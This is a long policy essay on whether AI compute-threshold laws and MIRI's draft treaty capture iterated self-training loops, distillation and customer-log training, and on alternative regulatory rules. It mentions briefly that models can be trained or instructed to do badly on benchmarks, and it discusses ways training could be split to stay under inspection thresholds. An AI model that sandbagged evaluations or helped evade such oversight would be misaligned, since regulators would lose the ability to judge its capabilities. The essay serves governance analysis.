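The compute behind runs bought from a closed model is hard to estimate, but this seldom matters. In the CoderForge project, the teacher processed or wrote about 46 billion tokens outside the cache. A buyer who knew only that the teacher had between 20 and 200 billion active weights would estimate between 1.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> and 1.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Even the higher figure is less than 0.2% of the EU threshold. To add 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a buyer would need about 2.5 trillion tokens from a model with 200 billion active weights.

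### California and New York

California's law has a higher threshold and gives fewer details. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", so the computation used to update a model's weights on an agent's runs counts. The law firm Cooley notes in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that post-training could push a model over the threshold even if pre-training did not.

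The statute's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, discarded samples or distillation. In reinforcement learning, generating runs is part of the procedure, so that computation probably counts. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the developer generates and stores the runs before fine-tuning starts. The statute refers to computing "for" fine-tuning, which could mean everything done in order to fine-tune the model, including generating the runs, or only the fine-tuning itself.

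Whether the laws count this computation could decide a close case. Suppose a developer used 9.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to pre-train a model, then ran a loop that used another 6% of that. If the developer kept a tenth of the generated tokens and trained on them once, the total is 1.007 × 10<sup>26</sup> if generation counts and 9.63 × 10<sup>25</sup> if it doesn't.

The question may not arise for many models. If Anthropic's figure of less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for most of its 2026 models was counted the way the statute requires, those models are not frontier models under California law.

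Once a model has passed the threshold, further rounds of training can trigger legal duties regardless of how many operations they use. Before releasing a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, the developer must publish a new transparency report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also explain how they decide which modifications are substantial. A round of training that used little compute but greatly improved a model's hacking ability could qualify, but the developer sets the criteria. These larger developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, normally every three months. The summaries could reveal a training loop that a developer runs on a model before release.

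The law is less clear about a company that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model. The modified model's total is still over 10<sup>26</sup> operations, because the original training run counts toward it. But the statute defines a frontier developer as one that "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and a company that added 1% to the original computation has arguably used only that 1%. New York's law defines a frontier developer the same way, and the law firm Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether that law covers them.

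The legislature knew that the definition would miss some models. It acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that more legislation may then be needed.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act once covered stronger-teacher training. Its first version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also applied to models distilled from a frontier model. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that distillation meant using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. The clause applied if the smaller model's computing cost exceeded $5 million, even if its own training used far fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

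That clause would have covered a company that spent heavily on copying a frontier model's abilities, but not the $130,000 CoderForge collection or most academic projects. It also would not have covered training a model on its own runs, because the student is then no smaller than the teacher.

In March 2026, Governor Hochul signed amendments that removed the clause on distillation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now defines a frontier model in almost the same words as California's law. Computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts, but it is as unclear as in California whether computation used to generate the trajectories does. Without the clause, New York could hardly argue that a student model's total includes the computation that trained its teacher.

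A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the Act, which could help clear up the rest. California's law gives no agency a similar power. Both laws could lose their force if Congress overrides state AI laws, as the White House has urged.

### A ban that doesn't depend on computation

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a federal proposal that has not become law, would instead permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced the bill on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that, at the time of the announcement, the full text was not yet public and the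 level of support was unclear.

Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence by what a system can do. The ban would cover a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, one that "can easily be modified" to do so, or one that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

Under this definition, it doesn't matter whether a model gained its abilities from pre-training, its own runs or a teacher model's runs. The definition also applies to systems, so a model and its scaffold could qualify together even if the model alone did not.

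The words "easily be modified" could mean that the ban already applies to a permitted model if a developer could turn it into a prohibited one with a few rounds of training that use little compute. But someone would have to show in advance that those rounds would work, which is difficult because the gains from repeated rounds often level off and are hard to predict. A court would also need to decide what "easily" means for a procedure that uses little compute but requires hard tasks, a reliable verifier and a skilled team.

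The temporary pause would cover "advanced" development short of superintelligence, so how it treated the loop would depend on how the law defined "advanced" and on the regulator's later rules.

### Four sources of runs

The table shows how these texts apply to the computation that produced the runs. It leaves out the training that follows because the weight updates count under all the compute rules. "Settled" means the answer is directly in the text, though a court could still disagree.

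| Source of the runs | EU guidelines, for the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold | Erben and colleagues' proposal | California and New York | Proposed federal ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own private runs | Settled: they count, failures included | Open: they count in reinforcement learning, but probably not in filtered fine-tuning | Open: they probably count in reinforcement learning; fine-tuning is unclear | Makes no difference |
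| A published data set | Settled for other people's data: it doesn't count. Open for the developer's own | Settled: it doesn't count | Open: it probably doesn't count | Makes no difference |
| Runs bought from a stronger model | Settled: generating them counts, but training the teacher doesn't | Settled: reusable runs don't count | Open: they probably don't count | Makes no difference |
| Logs of ordinary customer use | Open | Open: they probably don't count | Open: they probably don't count | Makes no difference |

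In Europe, it is unclear whether developers must count the computation behind a data set they published themselves. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because it may be impossible to recognise. A developer can easily recognise its own data, but the wording of the exemption makes no such distinction. Together AI trained a student model on runs it had released, and generating them took 3.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> of the round's 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Read literally, the guidelines would let it leave out that part. To use the exemption, a leading developer would have to publish its runs, which would give them to every competitor.

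Customer logs are a harder case because the computation that produced them has already served a commercial purpose. A company that sells a coding agent can record the agent's runs for customers and, where its terms allow, train on the successful ones. The customers supply the tasks and often judge the results too, by accepting or rejecting a patch.

The guidelines could be read to count this computation, because the logs contain text that a model generated, aren't publicly accessible, and contribute to the model's capabilities. The preamble to the Act supports the opposite reading, because it refers to activities "intended to enhance" a model's capabilities before deployment. Answering a customer's request happens after deployment and isn't intended to improve the model, although the company may use the logs to train an unreleased version.

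The readings can give very different totals. Suppose a model with 42 billion active weights processes a trillion tokens a day for customers, and the company trains on 10 billion tokens from the logs. Generating those 10 billion tokens took about 8 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, which is negligible. But if the company had to count all the traffic it searched through, as it would count discarded samples, the total would grow by more than 8 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP a day. After four months, it would pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP from customer traffic alone.

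The Commission seems unlikely to insist on the full count, since a model's legal status would then depend on its popularity. Counting only the selected logs would be more workable, but it would depart from the rule that when a developer generates 100 samples and uses 10, all 100 count. If none of the logs count, the companies with the most customers will have the most runs they can train on without reporting the computation that produced them.

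## How far could the loop go under a cap on training?

Existing laws use training compute to decide which models deserve scrutiny. A stricter rule would ban large training runs but let people keep using existing models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to be catastrophic, has drafted a treaty of this kind. If the treaty counted each round of the loop as a separate run, a developer could run small rounds on an existing model indefinitely. If it counted the rounds together, the treaty would allow about 50. Nobody knows what 50 rounds would achieve, because the experiments with repeated filtering and fine-tuning described so far stop at about five.

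### The draft treaty

MIRI's researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They acknowledge that governments lack the political will to adopt it today. The draft sets three limits:

- Above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a developer must report a training run in advance, open its code and data to inspection, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
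- Above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the draft prohibits post-training.
- Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, it prohibits all training.

Runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP need no approval or monitoring. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, repeats the same three numbers.

The limit on post-training matters most for the loop, because the draft defines post-training to include any training of a model that existed before the treaty took effect. A developer who wants to improve an existing model can therefore use only up to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, not 10<sup>24</sup>. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with published weights. Governments can't stop people from running those models, but they can try to prevent large modifications.

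In a separate post on the thresholds, MIRI says it would rather limit what models can do, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need, so MIRI set the thresholds below what frontier models used at the time. DeepSeek-V3, a strong open model, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and a run of 10<sup>24</sup> would cost around a million dollars. Setting the thresholds below the frontier also allows for better algorithms. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, so after two years 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would achieve what had taken 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The lowest threshold is high enough that hobbyists shouldn't cross it by accident. MIRI calls choosing 10<sup>24</sup> a gamble that nobody could build a superintelligence with that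 much compute and the algorithms and data available before the treaty.

### Does the text cover the loop?

The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "iterative self-play", so every weight update in the loop counts as training. But the articles have no provision on distillation or synthetic data, and no rule for adding successive runs together.

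Whether generation compute counts toward the cap probably depends on the procedure, as it does under the state laws. Regulators could count the runs that a model generates during reinforcement learning, but producing a stored collection of runs looks like ordinary use of an existing model, which the treaty permits. A developer who kept 1% of the generated tokens and trained on them once could use 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for generation and only 10<sup>23</sup> for the updates.

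That much generation would be hard to hide. The draft requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (NVIDIA chips widely used for AI) to be in a facility that inspectors monitor. The inspectors' main job is to check that the chips aren't doing prohibited training, but collecting trajectories is inference, not training. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify whether somebody is creating a new model than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous.

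The treaty would also restrict research on new methods that would greatly reduce the compute needed for advanced AI, and on training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". Splitting one loop into many small runs to avoid inspection arguably fits the second description. But rejection-sampling fine-tuning is an old method, and MIRI expects that algorithms predating the treaty would be allowed in monitored runs.

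New scaffolds are a borderline case. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to cover advances in inference algorithms, but their draft encourages research on specific applications, which might include a scaffold for repairing software. No inspector would see the code for runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, so enforcement would depend on interviews with researchers, intelligence work and whistleblowers.

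### Counting the rounds

By the simple estimate, a round the size of Together AI's CoderForge project would take 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, a fifth of the monitoring threshold. If regulators count each round separately, a developer running rounds of this size never has to report anything, and the law doesn't limit the number of rounds.

The available hardware would still limit the pace. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, at half their top speed in a low-precision number format. At that rate, a round would take about 35 hours, and the cluster would complete about 250 a year. A real loop would be slower because chips generate text inefficiently. At 10% of top speed, the cluster would complete about 50 rounds a year. The chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

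If compute instead accumulates from the day the treaty takes effect, the limits allow the following numbers of complete rounds:

| What counts in each round | FLOP per round | Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | Up to 10<sup>23</sup> | Up to 10<sup>24</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass of weight updates, without generation | 1.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 7 | 76 | 769 |
| Generation and updates, simple estimate | 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 5 | 50 | 500 |
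| Generation and updates, with repeated passes and rereading | 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 1 | 14 | 142 |

The last column is mostly theoretical, because any round on an existing model is post-training and falls under the limit of 10<sup>23</sup>. The same limit applies to post-training models built after the treaty starts.

Regulators could also count all the compute used to train a model, including its original pre-training. DeepSeek-V3 would then be over 10<sup>24</sup> already, so no further rounds would be legal. But this would make the separate allowance for post-training useless for the models that Scher and colleagues had in mind, so they probably didn't intend it.

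Even a cumulative count misses some training if it follows only the weights. If the developer starts again from the original model each round and trains it on better data, as in STaR, the final weights have been through only one round of updates, even after 50 rounds. To count the other 49, regulators would have to trace the training data back to the models that produced it.

AlphaGo Zero shows how much the definition of a run matters. It used about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in total. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, infers from the number of games it played that it went through about 1,160 cycles of search and training. Each cycle took about 2.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, far below the level that requires a report. Under the treaty's wording on self-play, however, the whole project would probably count as a single run, and inspectors would have had to approve it. They could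 treat an automated loop for a language model the same way. That wording would be harder to apply to rounds that different companies ran months apart.

The draft does let its technical authority adjust to surprises. The authority can test models from declared training runs, and its director can tighten the thresholds immediately for 30 days. But a developer doesn't have to declare rounds below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, so the authority might never test the models most likely to reveal this problem.

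### What could those rounds buy?

The treaty would still allow many of the specialised gains described earlier. The website agent from He and colleagues used about 1.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP over five rounds, less than one-seventieth of the monitoring threshold. A round the size of CoderForge's, which made a student model much better at fixing software bugs, would also fall below the threshold. A small team could keep producing specialised models like these without telling anyone.

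Larger gains in reasoning have taken more compute. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. That training used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. If pre-training took 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the reinforcement learning took roughly 6 × 10<sup>23</sup>, which is six times the treaty's limit for an existing model. If every step used the same amount of compute, the developers would have reached the limit after about 1,300 steps.

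OpenAI's o1 made a similar jump. It scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, which Epoch AI believes was its starting model. The reasoning training probably took less than 10% of the compute used for GPT-4o's pre-training. For a model pre-trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, 10% would be ten times the limit. Part of o1's gain came from thinking longer about each question, which the treaty would not restrict.

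Xiaomi's reinforcement learning improved MiMo-V2.6-Pro by about 14 points on long programming tasks, using somewhere between 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Inspectors could approve the run if the lower estimate is right, but the higher estimate is five times the treaty's limit. The limit therefore falls within the range where developers already get substantial improvements in general agents.

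Any estimate beyond these cases is guesswork. To illustrate, suppose the first round improves a model as much as doubling its pre-training compute would, and the gain from each later round, measured in doublings, shrinks by a fixed ratio. The table shows how much the total gain depends on that ratio.

| Doublings from each round, relative to the previous round | Equivalent compute after 5 rounds | Equivalent compute after 50 rounds |
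|---|---|---|
| Half as many | 3.8 times the original | 4 times |
| Nine-tenths as many | 17 times | About 990 times |

Both ratios are invented, and no experiment has measured the true one over 50 rounds. With a fixed scaffold and set of tasks, the evidence fits the first row better, because gains often stalled after two or three rounds. Reaching the second row would require a steady supply of harder tasks, reliable ways to check them, and probably better scaffolds. Harder tasks also increase the compute each round takes, so fewer rounds would fit under the cap.

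Five rounds would therefore probably produce a better specialist rather than a new generation of general models. There is too little evidence about 50 rounds to rule out a larger effect.

Distillation from existing frontier models is a separate problem for the cap. If a developer trains a new model from scratch on an old model's outputs, the draft treaty counts this as pre-training and allows 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, ten times the limit for improving the old model directly. That is enough to train a model with 20 billion weights on 8 trillion tokens. The draft does not count the old model's training compute toward the new model's total.

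Such a student could be much stronger than past models trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which would weaken MIRI's assumption about data quality. The student probably wouldn't surpass its teacher by much, if at all. The greater danger is that a small model with nearly frontier-level skills could run on hardware too small for inspectors to track. Inspectors would at least see the training data before a run of this size, and could refuse to approve the run.

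### Could repeated rounds bring back rapid growth?

Toby Ord, the Oxford researcher who wrote the Forethought essay mentioned at the start, makes the best-known argument that they could. He starts by citing an estimate that using ten times as much inference on a task can help as much as using 3 to 10 times as much compute in pre-training, though the benefit often runs out after a few factors of ten. In his example, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could use 10,000 times as much inference and perform like one trained with 10<sup>27</sup>.

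Using so much inference on every task would be very expensive, but repeating the loop could train some of the benefit into the model. Each cycle could take much less time than pre-training a new model. Ord thinks a language model trained this way might improve its own general intelligence, much as AlphaGo Zero improved at Go. This matters for a training cap because the treaty would leave people free to amplify the models they already have.

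Ord says that this may not work. The process could level off early, need a larger model at every step, take too long per cycle, or require years of engineering. In October 2025, he wrote that no laboratory had visibly succeeded with it for language models, which "should give pause regarding its usefulness". He also points to xAI's Grok 4, which used about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for post-training, a thousand times the treaty's limit, and in his view did not improve very much.

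Later evidence partly supports Ord and partly supports his doubts. Developers now routinely train specialist copies of a model and distil them back into one, so a single cycle clearly works. But Gai and colleagues found that student models of the same size often couldn't absorb a large search, as Ord feared when he wrote that each step might need a larger model.

The answer also depends on what counts as a cycle. Reinforcement learning samples attempts, scores them and updates the weights at every step, so DeepSeek-R1-Zero arguably went through 8,000 very small cycles. But each cycle amplified the model only by giving it a handful of tries, and the gains came on tasks with answers that software could check. No published experiment shows a language model improving across general work the way AlphaGo Zero improved at Go.

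Ord is also concerned about secrecy. In his reading, the European rules require oversight only when a company puts the model on the market there. A company could therefore repeat the loop many times before outsiders learned how capable its best model had become. MIRI's draft would narrow this gap for runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP by requiring a report before training starts.

### Does total compute still identify the models that matter?

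Epoch AI objects to compute thresholds mainly because some FLOP improve a model far more than others. It estimates that GPT-4o's scores would hardly have changed if OpenAI had used o1's extra compute to continue pre-training it. A regulator who counts only total compute would therefore miss most of the difference between the two models. As developers shift compute towards more productive kinds of training, a model could stay well below a threshold and still exceed the abilities that the threshold's drafters had in mind.

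A training compute total for the finished model can also leave out much of the computation used to produce it. DistilBERT, a small early language model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The developers of Kimi K2, a more recent model, used other models to create entire practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. The total also doesn't count scaffolds, and Ansari found that none of the existing threshold regimes imposes any obligation on inference.

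Heim and Koessler answered part of this objection in 2024. They expected post-training to improve models considerably, but not enough for a small model to "leapfrog" one pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute. The developer of the large model can use the same techniques, and some of them work better on larger models. A company that deliberately cuts its compute while using the same methods gets a weaker model, which makes the threshold hard to cheat. Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators could add a safety margin of about a factor of ten to allow for future improvements in post-training.

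MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which rivals Claude Opus 5, offers a rough test of that forecast. If Claude Opus 5 is among the models that Anthropic says took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, it used at most about 12 times as much compute as Xiaomi's model. That gap is close to the suggested margin, and better algorithms or data may explain part of it. One comparison can't show whether the forecast is right, but this gap is smaller than the several orders of magnitude that would refute it.

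The most practical defence of compute thresholds is that the alternatives have drawbacks. Transformer's late-2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without a threshold, regulators would have to test every new model for dangerous abilities, which large companies could afford but start-ups couldn't. Regulators can measure other signs of importance, such as the number of users, only after release. New dangers have also seemed most likely to appear first in the most compute-intensive models.

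A Transformer article describes two ways a law could deal with models like o1. The law could also count the compute used in reinforcement learning or inference, or it could cover any model whose abilities match those of models above the threshold. The article calls the second option "a bit of a fudge". That option also brings back some of the work the threshold was supposed to avoid, since somebody has to test the smaller models to find out which ones qualify.

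Epoch AI and Ord agree more than they appear to. Epoch AI accepts that counting compute has practical advantages, and it expects frontier abilities to keep appearing among the models with the most compute. Ord thinks the most capable models will probably combine large training runs with heavy inference, and he doesn't want regulators to abandon thresholds.

But this agreement is about using compute to choose which models to test, which works as long as models with more compute usually remain more capable than models with less. A cap is more demanding because every model below it must stay safe. If the loop makes all models stronger, models below the cap can become unsafe even if the ranking stays the same.

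Heim and Koessler's defence of compute as a first filter therefore doesn't justify MIRI's use of thresholds. MIRI answers that testing won't protect anyone if the first superintelligence already exists by the time it is tested. So a limit has to apply before training, it argues, and the only way to allow for ignorance is to set that limit low.

How low a cap would have to be depends on how efficient training can become. Scher and colleagues concede that an innovation that made much better use of inference or fine-tuning "would pose a major risk to the agreement and its verification", and it might come with little warning. They cite the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By one estimate, it cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. One reader of MIRI's post thought that even 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP might be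 enough for a superintelligence. A single H100 could do that much computing in about 27 hours, and no inspection system could realistically stop everyone who owns one.

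## What kind of rule could catch the loop, and at what cost?

Lawmakers who want to catch the loop without policing every chip could count more of the computation, follow a model through its later versions, test what it can do, supervise the company that trains it, or restrict the training data or the research.

### Count the generation compute

The smallest change would be for every jurisdiction to count the computation used to produce the trajectories, as the European Commission mostly does already. The trigger would still be a total, such as 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting all the computation a developer uses to develop a model, including creating data, training a teacher, and training versions that the developer later abandons.

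They exempt models and data that the developer got free from others, because nobody can reliably trace the computation behind them and everyone else can use them too. But they suggest counting a developer's own releases from the six months or so before the project began. This would close the gap in the European guidelines that might let Together AI leave out runs it had published itself.

The regulator would receive an itemised, auditable report with reasons for every estimate and exemption. A developer that buys runs from a closed model may not know how much computation they took, but it knows what it paid. Casper and colleagues therefore want a separate threshold for cost.

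Erben and colleagues would leave out abandoned versions as well as reusable data, because they want figures that are easy to produce and compare. Casper and colleagues worry more that developers will move work into whatever category the law exempts.

For a developer running its own model on its own chips, the extra work is mostly keeping logs. Some exemptions would cause arguments, though. For example, Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, but removing cheating runs from the training set makes a model both safer and better at its job.

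Counting all the compute would still change little for most loops, because a round the size of CoderForge uses less than a thousandth of the European threshold.

### Add up compute over a model's ancestors

A law could count all the computation used to produce a model's weights, regardless of which companies did the training. This would close the European gap just below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, where one company trains a model and another company's further training takes it over the threshold. The regulator would need a record of which model each new model was built from and how much compute was added at each step.

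The difficulty is that one model can have many descendants. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on one website. If a parent model is over the threshold, every hobbyist's version of it is too. They would therefore count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, in one round or across several. They proposed this for a US executive order that President Trump has since revoked, but other laws could adopt it.

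The 15% comes from a scaling law in which a model's prediction error falls as compute to the power 0.15. Measured errors vary by about 1%, so Pistillo and Villalobos treat a 2% fall as the smallest reliable improvement. The compute must then grow by a factor of

0.98<sup>−1/0.15</sup> ≈ 1.144

or 14.4%, which they round up.

This cut-off would exempt most of the loops described earlier. Together AI's weight updates used 0.06% of its student's pre-training compute, and the reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro used about 6% at most. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, at about 20%, would exceed it. The scaling law describes how well a model predicts text in general, but an agent can get much better at fixing bugs while its ability to predict text in general hardly changes.

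The law could also take a student model's teacher into account. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest covering any student whose teacher is above the threshold, or making the threshold ten times lower for students. They chose ten because distilled models can be up to about ten times smaller than their teachers. Pistillo and Villalobos thought regulators could cope, since fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at the time. But a European threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would put Together AI's bug-fixing student, at about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, in the same legal class as the most advanced general models.

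It is also unclear what should count as ancestry. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a listed model that helps discover a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a new model below the threshold. The new model depends on the listed one, even though it receives neither weights nor training data from it.

### Require notice when the weights change

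A rule could require developers to notify the regulator whenever they change the weights of a listed model. The regulator would need a list of models and a digital fingerprint of each one's weights. The rule would cover all four sources of runs, because the developer updates the weights in every case.

Taken literally, the rule would be unworkable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning changed the weights 8,000 times. Ball and Ramakrishnan object to requiring significant disclosures for every minor change to a model's weights or scaffold, and doubt that lawmakers can define in advance which changes matter. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes one attempt to define them, a vetoed California bill that treated a fine-tuned model as a new one only if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Every loop with a compute estimate in the earlier sections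 is far below that threshold.

A more practical version would require developers to notify the regulator before they release a changed model or start using it internally. Covering internal use would address Ord's concern about rounds that outsiders never see. But the regulator would learn only that a model has changed, and someone would still have to find out whether it has become more capable.

### Test the model before and after

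Testers could compare a model before and after an update, both with and without a scaffold. Let *b*<sub>0</sub> and *s*<sub>0</sub> be the old model's scores without and with the scaffold, and let *b*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>1</sub> be the new model's. The share of the scaffold's benefit that the model can now supply itself is

(*b*<sub>1</sub> − *b*<sub>0</sub>) / (*s*<sub>0</sub> − *b*<sub>0</sub>)

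Ye and colleagues' model scored 23.3% with one plain tool and 41.7% in specialised scaffolds, a gain of 18.4 points. After training, it scored 44.3% with the plain tool, a gain of 21.0 points, so the share is 21.0/18.4, or 114%. If *s*<sub>1</sub> is also higher than *s*<sub>0</sub>, the new model can produce better runs for another round of training.

Testing in only one setting can mislead, since some trained models, such as the SkillRL agent, do much worse without their scaffold.

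These tests work regardless of where the training runs came from or how much computation they took. The testers need access to both versions of the model, so the developer has to keep the old one. They also need a good scaffold, or they will underestimate what users can get out of the model.

Erben and colleagues list several problems with using benchmarks in law. Scores depend on how testers word the instructions, and they vary by chance from one run to the next. Most benchmarks cover a narrow skill, and a low score doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. Developers can also train or instruct a model to do badly. Combining many benchmarks into one score helps with some of these problems.

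The law also has to specify when testing is due. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if duties begin only when a developer finds a dangerous ability, developers have a reason not to look. Requiring tests at fixed times, such as before each release, avoids this. Ansari would keep compute thresholds as a first screen for potentially capable models. This limits the number of tests but misses a small model that has improved a lot. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, wants Congress to direct a federal standards centre to define frontier models by their capabilities and update the definition regularly.

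### Regulate the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample wording covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general AI. A covered company would regularly report major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model or system it is training, storing or using. It would also report any major decision likely to increase capability greatly, whether it concerns a new model, scaffold or kind of training.

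For a large company, this would cover the loop wherever the runs came from. The regulator wouldn't have to decide whether the fifth round produced a new model, or whether discarded runs count as training. The reports would also cover many small models working together in one scaffold, which a threshold for single models can miss.

The regulator needs the company's accounts to apply the trigger, and then enough access to check the company's reports. If a company spreads its spending over several subsidiaries, Ball and Ramakrishnan would treat them as one business, as banking and labour law already do. They estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers, so the rule would burden few companies.

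However, it would miss everyone else. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities might spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work. Ball and Ramakrishnan would invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. They also mention a mixed rule, in which training one model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP brings all of a company's risky activities under supervision.

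### Restrict the use of outputs as training data

A law could go further than OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use and forbid all training on another company's outputs without permission. It would restrict training on a stronger teacher's outputs, but not training a model on its own runs. A ban on all model-written training data would cover both, but it would also end most reinforcement learning of language models.

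Even the narrower rule requires developers to know where their data came from. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), on a small Tamil language model, shows some of the work involved. The developers let frontier models write the user's side of training conversations but used only open models for the replies. An audit still found two places where text from frontier models had entered the data. There were also licensing problems. The Tamil translation of one data set was licensed for commercial use, although the English original is not. Some text came from software that reads scanned pages, and one such program's licence treats any model trained substantially on its output as a derivative.

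The company selling access to the stronger model is better placed to enforce a restriction, because it can see its customers' requests. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) proposes showing authorised users the model's full reasoning and everyone else an edited version that is less useful for training. It says providers may also need to control access and monitor behaviour.

The restriction would favour companies that already own a strong model. They could keep training on its outputs, while a newcomer would need a competitor's permission.

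### Restrict research on self-improvement

MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research that makes its training cap less effective. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, argues that governments need some such restriction to hold AI back for more than a few months. It cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

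Governments could track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Barnett thinks this might be feasible because few people can advance the frontier, so others would notice if a secret programme recruited them. But researchers can move to countries that don't cooperate, and states may refuse to open classified programmes to inspectors. If AI systems can do the research, interviewing humans becomes much less useful.

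The definition would be hard to write. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, finds that researchers use "self-improvement" to describe models that revise their own answers, training on self-generated data as in STaR, agents that rewrite their own code, and automated AI research. A broad ban would therefore cover much of today's post-training. According to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), developers already use agents widely for machine-learning engineering and for designing scaffolds. A narrow ban on new methods would not cover the basic loop, which public papers from 2022 already describe.

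### Which runs each rule would reach

The table applies each rule to the four sources of runs. For the first two rules, "counts" means only that the computation goes into a total, which may still be far below the threshold.

| Rule | Private own runs | Published data | A stronger model's runs | Customer logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count generation compute | Counts | Only the developer's own recent releases count | Counts, if necessary by estimate | Unclear, since the computation also served customers |
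| Add up ancestors, including teachers | Counts | Teacher counts if its identity is known | Teacher counts | The model that served the customers counts |
| Notice of changed weights | Listed models only | Listed models only | Listed models only | Listed models only |
| Tests before and after | Yes, if the tests cover the skill | Same | Same | Same |
| Regulate the developer | Large companies only | Large companies only | Large companies only | Large companies only |
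| Restrict other companies' outputs | No | Yes, if the origin is known | Yes | No, if the company's own model wrote them |
| Restrict new research | Only if the method is new | Same | Same | Same |

### Checking a run of a few hundred GPU-hours

Regulators can follow large pre-training runs because, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out, these runs need huge amounts of scarce chips and energy. A round of the loop may need very little of either. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at top speed, so 300 hours on one chip at 40% of that speed comes to 4.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. Eight chips could do this in a day and a half.

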